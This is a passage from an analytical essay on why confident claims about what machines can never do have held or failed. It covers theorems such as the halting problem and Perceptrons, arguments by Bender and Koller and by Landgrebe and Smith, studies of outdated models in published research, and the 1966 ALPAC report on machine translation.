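Medical researchers face the same problem when they study survival in patients who are mostly still alive, and their solution would work here. One could take every "never" claim in a fixed set of publications from, say, 1960 to 1980, set aside those that no observation could test, and record what share had been disproved after ten, twenty and forty years. That would show how quickly such claims are disproved and whether the rate has changed since machines began to learn from examples, but not how many of the remaining claims are true.

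## Which claims have held, and what do they have in common?

Some claims about what machines cannot do have held because they are theorems, and some because nothing a machine does could count against them. Others could still be disproved but haven't been yet.

### Theorems

The best-known theorem about the limits of computers concerns the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever, usually because of a bug. Programmers would like a tool that reads any program and its input and reports which will happen, but no such tool can exist. Alan Turing proved a closely related result in a paper published in January 1937.

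1. Suppose somebody has written the tool, H. Given the text of any program and an input, H always answers correctly, either "halts" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program, D asks H what that program would do with its own text as input. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. D asks H what D will do, and then does the opposite.
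4. Whatever H answered about D is wrong, so H does not always answer correctly, which contradicts the supposition.

The halting theorem applies to every computer program, present and future, but it rules out only a tool that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will stop. For example, a program called T2 can prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. The theorem also gives people no advantage over machines. Someone could write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Nobody knew whether that program would stop until Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

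A second theorem became famous for a conclusion that does not follow from it. It appeared in *Perceptrons*, which Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, and Seymour Papert published in 1969. Papert had attacked Hubert Dreyfus's paper on chess the year before. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Its output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

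A single unit of this kind cannot compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on". When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each input on its own must produce a 1, so each weight must be greater than the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. Adding a layer solves the problem. One unit detects "at least one", another detects "both", and a third outputs 1 when the first is on and the second is off.

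Minsky and Papert's main theorems were about larger networks that take an image as input, with each first-layer unit connected to only a small part of it. They proved that such a network cannot tell whether the number of dark points is odd or even unless at least one of these units is connected to the whole image. The theorems are still true, but many people took the book to have shown that neural networks in general were a dead end, although researchers already knew that networks with more layers can compute any logical function, and the book mentions this.

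Minsky and Papert themselves sometimes claimed more than they had proved. In a 1971 report to their funders, they admitted that virtually nothing was known about networks with an extra layer of perceptron units, but said they believed these could do little more than the simple kind. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, they predicted that networks trained by gradual adjustment would fail to scale up. They had no proof, and AlphaGo and language models have since shown they were wrong. Papert had criticized Dreyfus in 1968 for never asking what a much larger computer might do.

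The third theorem is about the transformer, the network design behind most language models. To produce each new token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published proofs that a single pass cannot solve some problems once the input is long enough, however the network is trained. Their proofs assume that the network stores numbers to limited precision, and they rely on a conjecture about circuits that most theorists believed but nobody had proved.

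Finding a ball hidden under one of five cups after a list of swaps means combining the swaps in order. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. Because the network has a fixed number of layers, a long enough list needs more rounds than it can perform. If the conjecture is true, no other method can handle lists of every length in a fixed number of rounds either.

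Writing out intermediate steps helps here, as it does with some of the limits Binghui Peng and colleagues proved. The model notes "cup 3" after the first swap, "cup 5" after the second, and so on, and each note depends only on the previous note and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is what theorists usually mean by a reasonable time. Reasoning models write thousands of such steps, so the limit on a single pass is weak evidence of what they can do. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, though, and training may not find them.

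### Claims about meaning and experience

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument about meaning is also a theorem in a sense, because its conclusion follows from their definitions. They call anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only on text has access only to form, so such training, in the words that Bowman quotes, "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

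They illustrated the point with a story. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. Its small talk is convincing. But when a bear chases the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

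The story adds to the definition a prediction that a system trained only on text will reveal its lack of understanding when something unusual happens. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear example and got useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the prediction has failed, at least for that example. The octopus was a poor guide to language models because it had overheard only two people, while a language model learns from much of what people have written about bears.

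The definition still stands because no performance in text could count against it. Bowman points out that, under this definition, a translation program that built a rich internal model of the world and consulted it for every sentence would still be translating without meaning. He also notes that the argument supports no strong prediction about models trained on more than text. Most leading models now also train on images and on people's judgements of their answers. A paper he criticises, by Jang and Lukasiewicz, cited the argument as a reason to try a new training technique, but their model still learned from text alone, so the technique could not have solved any problem the argument identified.

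In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) extend the claim to every machine, including one with a camera and a radio. Jobst Landgrebe runs a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They hold that stored words have no meaning until a person interprets them. They compare people who credit machines with understanding to someone who defines flying as "moving in the air" and so counts jumping up and down as flying.

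The comparison works because anyone can see the difference between jumping and flying. The corresponding difference for understanding is hard to find, because Landgrebe and Smith say that neither translation nor classification requires any grasp of meaning. The quality of a machine's translations is therefore no evidence for or against their claim. They also point out that language models invent facts when a question is unlike their training text, but this is a difference of degree that more data can reduce, and people invent facts too.

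They also hold that machines will never be conscious. A machine's behavior cannot settle this, as the argument over Geoffrey Jefferson's sonnet showed, but a good theory of consciousness might. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness and looked for them in AI systems. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method is only as reliable as the theories, which disagree with one another.

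### The claim that general intelligence is mathematically impossible

Landgrebe and Smith also make the broadest claim about behaviour that anyone now defends in detail, in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) cites Elon Musk's forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2025 and responds "not by 2025, not ever!" The claim about 2025 held. Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against machines with human-like general intelligence.

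They restated the argument in October 2026, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the living body in its natural and social surroundings, and it consists largely of coping with new situations there.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means that an average over many cases does not reveal how one case will develop over time.
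3. A learning program keeps the settings that gave the smallest average error on its training examples. That error is a reliable guide to new cases only if they come from the same statistical distribution as the examples.
4. Because of step 2, the new cases that matter never come from the same distribution.
5. People cannot write down adequate equations for such systems by hand either.
6. A computer can only run models, so without an adequate model, no amount of computing power will produce general intelligence.

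They explain "non-ergodic" with a gamble that the physicist Ole Peters uses. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so a large group of players gains about 5% a round. But one player who wins and loses equally often multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average because a few have won enormous amounts, while the typical player has 52 cents.

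The gamble also shows a weakness in the argument, because a very simple program can handle it. A player who stakes only a quarter of her money each round gains about 0.6% a round in the long run. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that real complex systems are far less regular than this. But non-ergodicity alone then does not put a process beyond computers, and the argument has to depend on other irregularities in the world.

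There is also a gap between steps 3 and 6. When new cases differ from the training examples, the mathematics no longer guarantees good performance, but it doesn't guarantee bad performance either. Language models, like people, often do well without a guarantee.

Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, asks what it means for people to cope with complex systems. Nobody can predict a hurricane exactly, and our best help comes from imperfect computer models. If that counts as coping, imperfect models are enough, and a machine can have them. If it doesn't, people can't cope either, and coping cannot be what makes us intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith reply in effect that the brain responds adequately to new situations "without any preparation", which describes the ability but doesn't explain why only a brain could have it.

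Simon also distinguishes copying a particular system from building another of the same kind. No model will predict to the minute when a given hurricane reaches land, but a computer can simulate a realistic storm. Similarly, a machine might have human-level intelligence without copying any particular person's brain. He admits this leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine.

Landgrebe and Smith's answer to a different objection has the same limitation. Some physicists argue that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. That is a good reply to anyone who plans to copy a brain particle by particle, but it doesn't apply to ChatGPT, which was not built that way.

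Rapaport (2023) argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Landgrebe and Smith have not justified the word "never". They write in their book that complex systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model", but they do not prove that unknown types would fail too. Rapaport also argues that their standard is too high. They ask self-driving cars for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, whereas a useful car only has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

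These objections show that the argument does not prove impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith may still be right that machines will remain unreliable in changing conditions, but that is a forecast and needs evidence.

#### Their answer to the benchmarks

The most obvious evidence against them is the rise in benchmark scores, and they spend several pages disputing it. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified and a study that hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. Some commercial models could guess the hidden answer, which is difficult without having seen the test. A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect whether a model's training data included test questions. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two replies, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one.

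Most of this criticism is fair, and Landgrebe and Smith draw a moderate conclusion from it: flawed benchmarks weaken the case that machines are becoming generally intelligent, but do not show that they can't become so. They are less careful with SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that its makers designed to resist contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out in September 2025, against more than 70% on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also harder, but not that scores rose quickly. OpenAI reported about 56% for GPT-5.2 that December.

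They then predict that tests built from fresh material will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this was false before they published it, because almost any paragraph a user types is a sequence nobody has written before. A more generous reading is that models will fail on problems unlike those they have seen. Their evidence is *The Illusion of Thinking*, whose puzzle results had already become much less convincing. Six weeks after they published, Alpöge and Claude had a proof that could not have been in any model's training data.

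Landgrebe and Smith could answer, consistently with the rest of their argument, that mathematics has strict rules and is what they call a logic system, so success there is no evidence about the open world. Conversation is therefore a better test, and they made a claim about it before the current models existed.

#### Their 2019 claim about conversation

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that it is mathematically impossible for a machine to master human dialogue "in its full generality". They argued that no known kind of mathematical model fits a conversation, that conversations vary too much for there ever to be enough examples to learn from, and that recordings of speakers' words leave out the much that is implicit in what they mean. As evidence, they noted that GPT-2 had answered only 4.1% of the questions correctly on its one test related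 to dialogue. They concluded that "most interlocutors will rapidly sense" that a machine is not a normal human being.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that people took GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73% of the time after five minutes. Meta's LLaMa 3.1, with the same instructions, was taken for the human 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from the people it competed with. GPT-4o, without a persona, got 21%, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a program from 1966. Since GPT-4o converses far better than ELIZA, the test evidently measures how well a program passes for a person more than how well it converses.

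*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) reported the opposite result. The experiment followed Turing's instructions more closely and had no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the time limit may not fully explain the different results.

The claim that most people will rapidly notice they are talking to a machine has failed, at least for five minutes of typing with a well-instructed model. The claim about full generality still stands, but it is almost impossible to refute, since one odd reply in one unusual conversation would be enough to save it. It matters a good deal to the larger argument because, according to Rapaport, the 2022 book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. If so, a machine that held its own in long, varied conversations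 with people who knew what to look for would refute the "never" by the book's own standard.

### Which kinds of claim fell

The table sorts some of the best-documented claims by the grounds given for them, with columns for scope and strength. "Held" means a claim with a deadline was still true when the deadline passed.

| Ground | One system or method | Any machine, with a time limit | Any machine, no time limit |
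|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures | Dreyfus on digital computers and chess: fallen | Levy's ten years for chess, and the 2017 panel's two years for pronoun puzzles and dishes: held. Hut's hundred years for Go: fallen | De Groot's "little hope" for chess programs: fallen |
| Missing ingredient | LeCun on text-only models and the pushed table: fallen | Bar-Hillel on translation in "the foreseeable future": held for about fifty years | Descartes on conversation, Bar-Hillel on the box in the pen, Levy and Murnane on the left turn: fallen. Descartes on the whole of life, Fletcher on novels: standing |
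| One system's error | Marcus on GPT-2, Dziri on GPT-4: true of the system tested. The reversal curse: standing for ordinary training | None | "Language models cannot", drawn from such errors: mostly fallen within two years |
| Theorem | Perceptrons, one pass through a transformer: standing | None | The halting problem: standing. "Neural networks cannot", drawn from *Perceptrons*: fallen |
| Definition | Bender and Koller on meaning: untestable | None | Taube on playing chess, Jefferson on feeling: untestable |

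Claims that machines cannot do a task because they lack something people rely on have done badly. They usually rested on a real observation about how people do the task, but also on the assumption that a machine would need the same thing and had no way to get it. Deep Blue played chess without a chess master's eye for a position, and translation programs learned about toy boxes from text.

Claims that rest on one system's mistakes fail sooner, because the next system is different. The reversal curse has lasted longer than similar claims, probably because Berglund and colleagues described a weakness in a training method that stays the same however large the model is.

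A time limit helps a claim hold most when it is short, as it was for David Levy and the 2017 panel. This is partly because a claim limited to ten years has less time to fail than a claim of "never", so dated claims would hold more often even if the people making them had no better judgment.

These claims are not a random sample, and they were sorted after their outcomes were known, when it is always possible to describe the survivors as the carefully worded ones. The rows also overlap, since Dreyfus appealed both to past failures and to a missing ingredient. A fair test would be for several people to independently sort a new set of claims today, and for someone else to check the results in ten years.

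### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke tried to explain such mistakes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints the chapter on what Clarke called failures of nerve, in which a forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they support. One of his examples is A. W. Bickerton, a professor who in 1926 dismissed the idea of reaching the Moon. Bickerton calculated that each gram leaving the Earth needs 15,180 calories, and that a gram of nitroglycerine supplies fewer than 1,500. His arithmetic was correct, but he wrongly assumed that the fuel must escape along with its load. A rocket can burn its fuel near the ground and leave it behind.

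The other kind is the failure of imagination, where the forecaster reasons well from everything known but does not allow for future discoveries. The chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) gives the example of Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we can never know what the stars are made of. The spectroscope proved him wrong by identifying chemical elements from their light.

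The claims about machines include both failures of nerve and failures of imagination. Yann LeCun's remark about the pushed table looks like a failure of nerve, since the web was already full of descriptions of spilled drinks. So does Dreyfus's claim that digital computers were near their limit at chess, because computers were getting faster every year. Descartes's claim was a failure of imagination, because he could hardly have foreseen a machine that changes its instructions while keeping its parts. Bar-Hillel's is somewhere in between, because he had thought of machines that learn to translate, but nobody in 1960 knew how much a network could learn from enough text.

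Landgrebe and Smith may be repeating Bickerton's mistake by requiring something the job may not need. They require the machine to have an adequate model of the whole complex system, just as Bickerton required the fuel to escape Earth's gravity.

Clarke's distinction is much easier to apply in hindsight. Before the discovery is made, a failure of imagination looks exactly like a correct claim of impossibility, unless somebody has a proof. All his examples are mistakes, so they can't show how often experts are right when they call something impossible. Clarke had trouble with forecasting too, saying in a talk around 1970 that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001.

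### Two claims that are still standing

Landgrebe and Smith end their 2026 paper by claiming that machines can never acquire practical skills that work below the level of consciousness, because "no pertinent training data could ever be made available". Like the claims about Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia and the left turn across traffic, this is a missing-ingredient claim about any machine, with no time limit. Those claims failed, so this one probably will too, though their history doesn't show when.

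Robot companies also provide more direct evidence when they record people steering robots through chores, because those recordings are training data for practical skill. A robot can learn from its own attempts too, though it will break things in the process. It is still uncertain whether anyone can collect enough good data for a robot to manage in a stranger's kitchen. The claim that nobody will do so by 2030 would be much easier to defend than the claim that the data cannot exist.

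Rodney Brooks's prediction that 50 big cities will not have driverless taxi services before 2028 rests, by contrast, on how slowly such services have spread. Only about thirteen months remain and Waymo is nowhere near 50 cities, so Brooks will very likely be right, but we will learn almost nothing from that about how widespread the services will be in 2035.

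## Why do outdated claims stay in circulation?

A claim about language models that rests on one system's mistakes has usually failed within about two years. People often keep repeating it after that, partly because the researcher tested one model in one particular way, and by the time a doctor or an official hears of the result, newer models have come out and the old one is no longer named.

### From one test to a claim about "AI"

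Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, illustrate this with an invented medical study.

1. A team tests how well GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, diagnoses patients. The team gives it no worked examples and does not let it reason at length, use tools or search the web.
2. The paper comes out in 2026, perhaps a year after the test, when much stronger models are available. The team does not mention which version of the model it used.
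3. In the abstract, the summary at the top of the paper, the team writes that "LLMs" (large language models) "fail at clinical diagnosis".
4. That weekend a newspaper runs the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".
5. People who write clinical guidance or policy papers cite the study, and a doctor concludes that AI can't diagnose patients.

The team honestly reports what it found, and the doctor draws a reasonable conclusion from the abstract, but the qualification "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search" is lost along the way.

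Gringras and Salahshoor measured how common such papers are by searching OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 records and kept the 18,574 in which researchers had tested a named model on an applied task, in a field such as medicine, law or coding, and reported a numerical result. They used an AI model to assess the abstracts and checked its results against 231 papers they had labelled themselves.

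Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, not just the models tested. The odds of this rose by about 23% with each year of publication. A general conclusion can be fair, for instance after a test of many leading models, but the count does not distinguish those cases from tests of a single weak model. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not trace any real result into a newspaper or a guideline, so the last two steps of their account are plausible but unproven.

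Missing details about the settings matter because the effects of several weak settings can multiply. If each of nine weak settings cuts a model's performance by a tenth, the model keeps 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of it. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that this is a simplification, since one setting can partly make up for another. They also did the calculation with a leading model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which fell from 80.8% to about 10%. But they had to estimate six of the nine steps, and the other three also involved switching to an older model, so the calculation is only an illustration. Readers usually can't check the settings for themselves. Only about a fifth of the full texts of papers on models that can reason at length disclose whether the researchers had turned reasoning on.

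### How far behind the best models are the tests?

Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI gives each model a single score, because release dates alone don't show how much weaker a tested model was. A company may release a strong and a weak model on the same day.

Such an index is difficult to make because different models have taken different benchmarks, just as students sit different exams. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. In the usual version, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about half marks, and a more capable model should score higher. The researchers look for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*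 (2025) describes the full approach.

Only differences between scores on the index are meaningful, because Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gap should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The index can underrate a specialised model that is excellent in its own field, and overrate one whose developer trained it to do well on particular benchmarks.

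In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points below the strongest model available at the time of the test. That is almost a full generation, since the average step between generations was about 12 points in the four pairs that Gringras and Salahshoor compared. The strongest models were improving by about 12.5 points a year, so the gap was roughly ten months of progress. The gap grew by about 4 points a year because the models in published tests improved only about two-thirds as fast as the strongest ones.

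The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text could be analysed give the test date. For the rest, the estimate assumes a date 180 days before publication. If the tests took place on the day of publication, the median gap would be 14.84 points, and if they took place a year earlier, it would be 3.83. In the 746 papers that give a date and cover a model with a score on the index, the gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. Researchers who record the date may also take more care in choosing a model, so these papers may not be typical. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

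### The age of a model and the currency of a claim

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days when the study came out. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for journal review. But in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest model was between 455 and 722 days old.

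Iacono chose the 40 studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects. He had no fixed search procedure, nobody else checked his coding, and every study happened to include an OpenAI model, so we can't generalize his medians to the field as a whole. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, also found long delays in a larger sample, though it wasn't random either. The 1,845 publications, which compared or evaluated language models, had a median age of 474 days. Among publications from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor's release.

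Iacono distinguishes model age, the time since a model's release, from claim currency, how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and tools have changed. He contrasts "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" with "Large language models achieve 68%". The first sentence will always be true if the test was accurate, but the second is about a changing group of models and may become false even if the experiment was sound.

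Iacono suggests that some kinds of claim go out of date faster than others. The categories in the table are his proposal, and he has not tested how quickly each kind ages.

| What the claim is about | Example | How quickly it may go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| What current models can do | AI cannot interpret a heart trace | Quickly, after a much better model comes out |
| How a product behaves | A chatbot refuses certain requests | Whenever the company changes the product |
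| The kinds of error models make | Models do worse when the wording changes | It varies, because a pattern can persist as scores improve |
| Effects on people and institutions | Students trust a chatbot's marking too much | Often slowly |

Claims that current models cannot do something belong in the first row. A study of trust can remain informative for years, although it may become less so if the product starts making fewer mistakes.

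### Old failures in new papers

Bowman wrote about a similar problem in 2021 and called it underclaiming, which means describing systems as less capable than the evidence shows. He gave the example of a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested programs that answer questions about a passage of text. They added misleading sentences to the passages, which fooled the programs but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original passages and 39 on one altered set. By 2019 a newer system, XLNet, scored 89 and 69. In 2020 an award-winning paper still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

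Bowman also sampled ten papers at random from those at a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None examined a model newer than the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years. Ten papers is a very small sample, and at another conference later that year he found a delay of about two years. Either delay is long enough to mislead someone reviewing the recent literature, because they will find the newest systems' successes alongside older systems' failures. Unless they notice that the systems are different, they may take the failures as a reason to doubt the successes.

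Papers with negative conclusions seem to be about as far out of date as papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor expected the negative papers to lag further behind the best models, but the gap was 0.29 points smaller for those papers, a difference small enough to be chance. These data don't support the suspicion that critics choose weak models on purpose.

But the same delay probably does more damage to claims about failures. A newer model can usually do what an older one did, so an old success is often still a good guide, but the newer model may well succeed where the older one failed. Bowman adds that researchers deliberately repeat successes on each new generation of models and try not to repeat failures.

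Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so we can't tell from their study how many negative conclusions a newer model would overturn. They note that a finding isn't necessarily false because it came from a model behind the frontier. Some old failures would persist in newer models, as the reversal curse has in models with ordinary training.

### The case for slow research

Researchers have good reasons not to switch to every new model. Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time, and that using an older model lets researchers check whether they can reproduce a reported effect. If they changed the model and the method together, they could not tell which caused a different result.

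A similar problem arises when researchers use a language model to grade other models' answers. *CARE-MH* (2026) reports that replacing the retired graders with newer ones in one benchmark for mental-health chatbots substantially shifted the scores on nearly every measure, even though the answers were identical. Scores on another benchmark stayed fairly stable. Someone who updated the grader along with the chatbot could therefore mistake a change in grading for progress.

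But sticking with an old model helps only if it is still available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that by 17 August 2026, ten of the fifteen models named in the study could no longer be queried. Researchers can avoid this by using models they can download and keep, though these are often not the most capable.

Cost and access probably also lead researchers to test weaker models. A strong model that reasons at length costs more to run than a free chatbot, and research grants may not cover it. Gringras and Salahshoor find this explanation plausible but did not measure its effect. Cost and access can't explain every case, since researchers could have run many of their BERT tests on DeBERTa with little extra work.

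Most of the delay in publishing a test of a model comes before a journal receives the paper, while researchers are choosing a model, running the test, writing it up or perhaps trying other journals. Gabashvili looked at 494 journal articles published after the newest model each one tested had a successor, and found that in 80.6% of them the successor was already available when the journal received the manuscript. Across all the articles with usable dates, the model was a median of 299 days old at submission, and publication took a median of 137 days more. People often blame the time journals take to review papers, and faster review would help, but it would shorten only the smaller part of the delay.

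Even a constant publishing delay matters more when models succeed each other faster. Trišović (2026) studied 62 models in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* and, according to Gabashvili, found that the time scientists spent using a model fell by 23% with each later release year.

The conflict between care and speed is sharpest in medicine. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) studied 11,628 records of medical research in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They found that the average age of the newest model in a study rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in spring 2026. Part of this rise was inevitable, since ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023. The median age was 21 months in randomised trials, the strongest kind of medical evidence, compared with three months in preprints.

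Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag because of the models researchers choose, not because trials are slow. They found that 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updates, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that were still being updated, trials were no further behind than other kinds of study.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Suppose a team began a trial in 2023 with GPT-3.5, an obvious choice at the time, and published it two years later. The analysis would count the team as having chosen a discontinued model, although the model became outdated because the trial took so long. The comparison of current model families also included only 22 trials.

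### Dated wording and checklists

The easiest remedy is to word claims more precisely. Bowman proposed that anyone describing a model's failure say what kind of model it was, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. Iacono recommends naming the exact version, the date and the settings, and using the past tense. In the invented medical study, the team could have written, "In March 2025, GPT-4o mini, without web search or extended reasoning, misdiagnosed 40 of 100 cases." A journalist could still turn that into a headline about AI in general, but would have to leave out more detail.

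Iacono also suggests that when a journal accepts a paper, the researchers add a short note listing newer models and the conclusions they might affect. If the main claim is important and likely to change, they could rerun a small set of test cases, including the hardest ones and the most serious kinds of error, on a newer model. They would keep the original results and publish the new ones separately, with a date. Only three of his 40 studies clearly included such an update.

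Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items:

- the exact version of the model
- whether the claim is about the best models or a cheaper kind
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that this would take about two sentences. Oddly, the date of the test is not one of the three, although so few papers give it. A separate specification for the checklist does require the date, and they acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two.

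A checklist is unlikely to achieve much unless journals enforce it. CONSORT-AI, a standard for medical trials of AI, already lists the algorithm's version as an item to report, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues could identify the version in only half of the randomised trials that named a model. They did find improvement in medical research generally. Among all the papers that named a model, the share with enough detail to identify the version rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026.

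None of this makes an old test newer, so Gabashvili suggests that researchers publish their data, code and results before the journal finishes its review. Iacono would likewise put dated results in preprints and leave journals to examine the claims meant to last. Early results may contain mistakes that reviewers would have caught, so this works best where other people can rerun the test. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028 to see whether the gap has narrowed, but they note that the repeat could not show whether checklists were the reason.

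## What have such claims done to funding, law and public policy?

Outdated claims do the most damage when officials spend money or write rules because of them. But a policy document may also include such a claim when officials made the decision for other reasons. A rough test is whether the rest of the document would still support the decision without the claim.

### The ALPAC report on machine translation

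By the mid-1960s, American agencies had been funding research on machine translation, mostly from Russian, for about a decade. Three of them, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which published its report in November 1966.

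ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of machine translation, which it defined as turning a text into useful English with no human editing. This was a weaker claim than the one people remember, that machines cannot translate. The committee thought a sudden success very unlikely but admitted that nobody could rule it out. It also quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical.

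The committee relied on tests, not on an argument from principle like Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's. In one study, people reading unedited machine translations of Russian physics texts were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the machine translations helped, but they then saved little money.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Translators on the Air Force's staff | $40 |
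| Air Force machine translation, edited by people | $36 |
| Translators on contract | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service, which used contract translators | $16 |

The first three prices are per 1,000 Russian words and the last is per 1,000 English words. An English translation usually has more words than its Russian original, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks.

ALPAC also found that there was no shortage of translators. About 500 were registered with the government employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need. So its advice rested on two premises, that useful machine translation was not in sight and that the country could manage without it.

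The ALPAC report recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, along with practical work to make human translation faster and cheaper. John Pierce, the committee's chairman, suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. The National Academy of Sciences added his suggestion to the published report because some people feared that officials who read only the report would cut that research too.

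Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a history of the ALPAC report, says that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years and that researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in the subject. He also thinks people exaggerate its effect. Three university projects had already finished by 1964, and Georgetown University, whose system the committee singled out, had received no funding after 1963. Two other projects continued into the 1970s. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, counted only a few American institutions with projects and wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose".

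The judgement was mostly right for its time. Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and did not justify the spending. The committee was also right to recommend tools for human translators. In a German military experiment, translators with ordinary dictionaries took 66% longer on average than those with a computer-printed list of the technical terms in the text. The list also cut errors by a third.

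But the committee treated some of its evidence unfairly. It printed samples from four systems without mentioning that two were still prototypes, and compared them with a 1954 demonstration that had used a handful of selected sentences. When it asked 22 translators to edit machine output, eight found this harder than translating, six about the same and eight easier, yet the main text quoted at length a translator who disliked it. The report also said the government had spent $20 million on American machine translation research, a figure people still repeat, but Hutchins estimates that it was $12 or $13 million.

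The committee's more serious fault was that it considered only American government and scientific readers of Russian, leaving out businesses and every other language. Work continued in Europe and Japan, and Hutchins thinks the United States fell behind in handling many languages. Neither the committee nor the agencies set a date for reviewing the question.

### The Lighthill report

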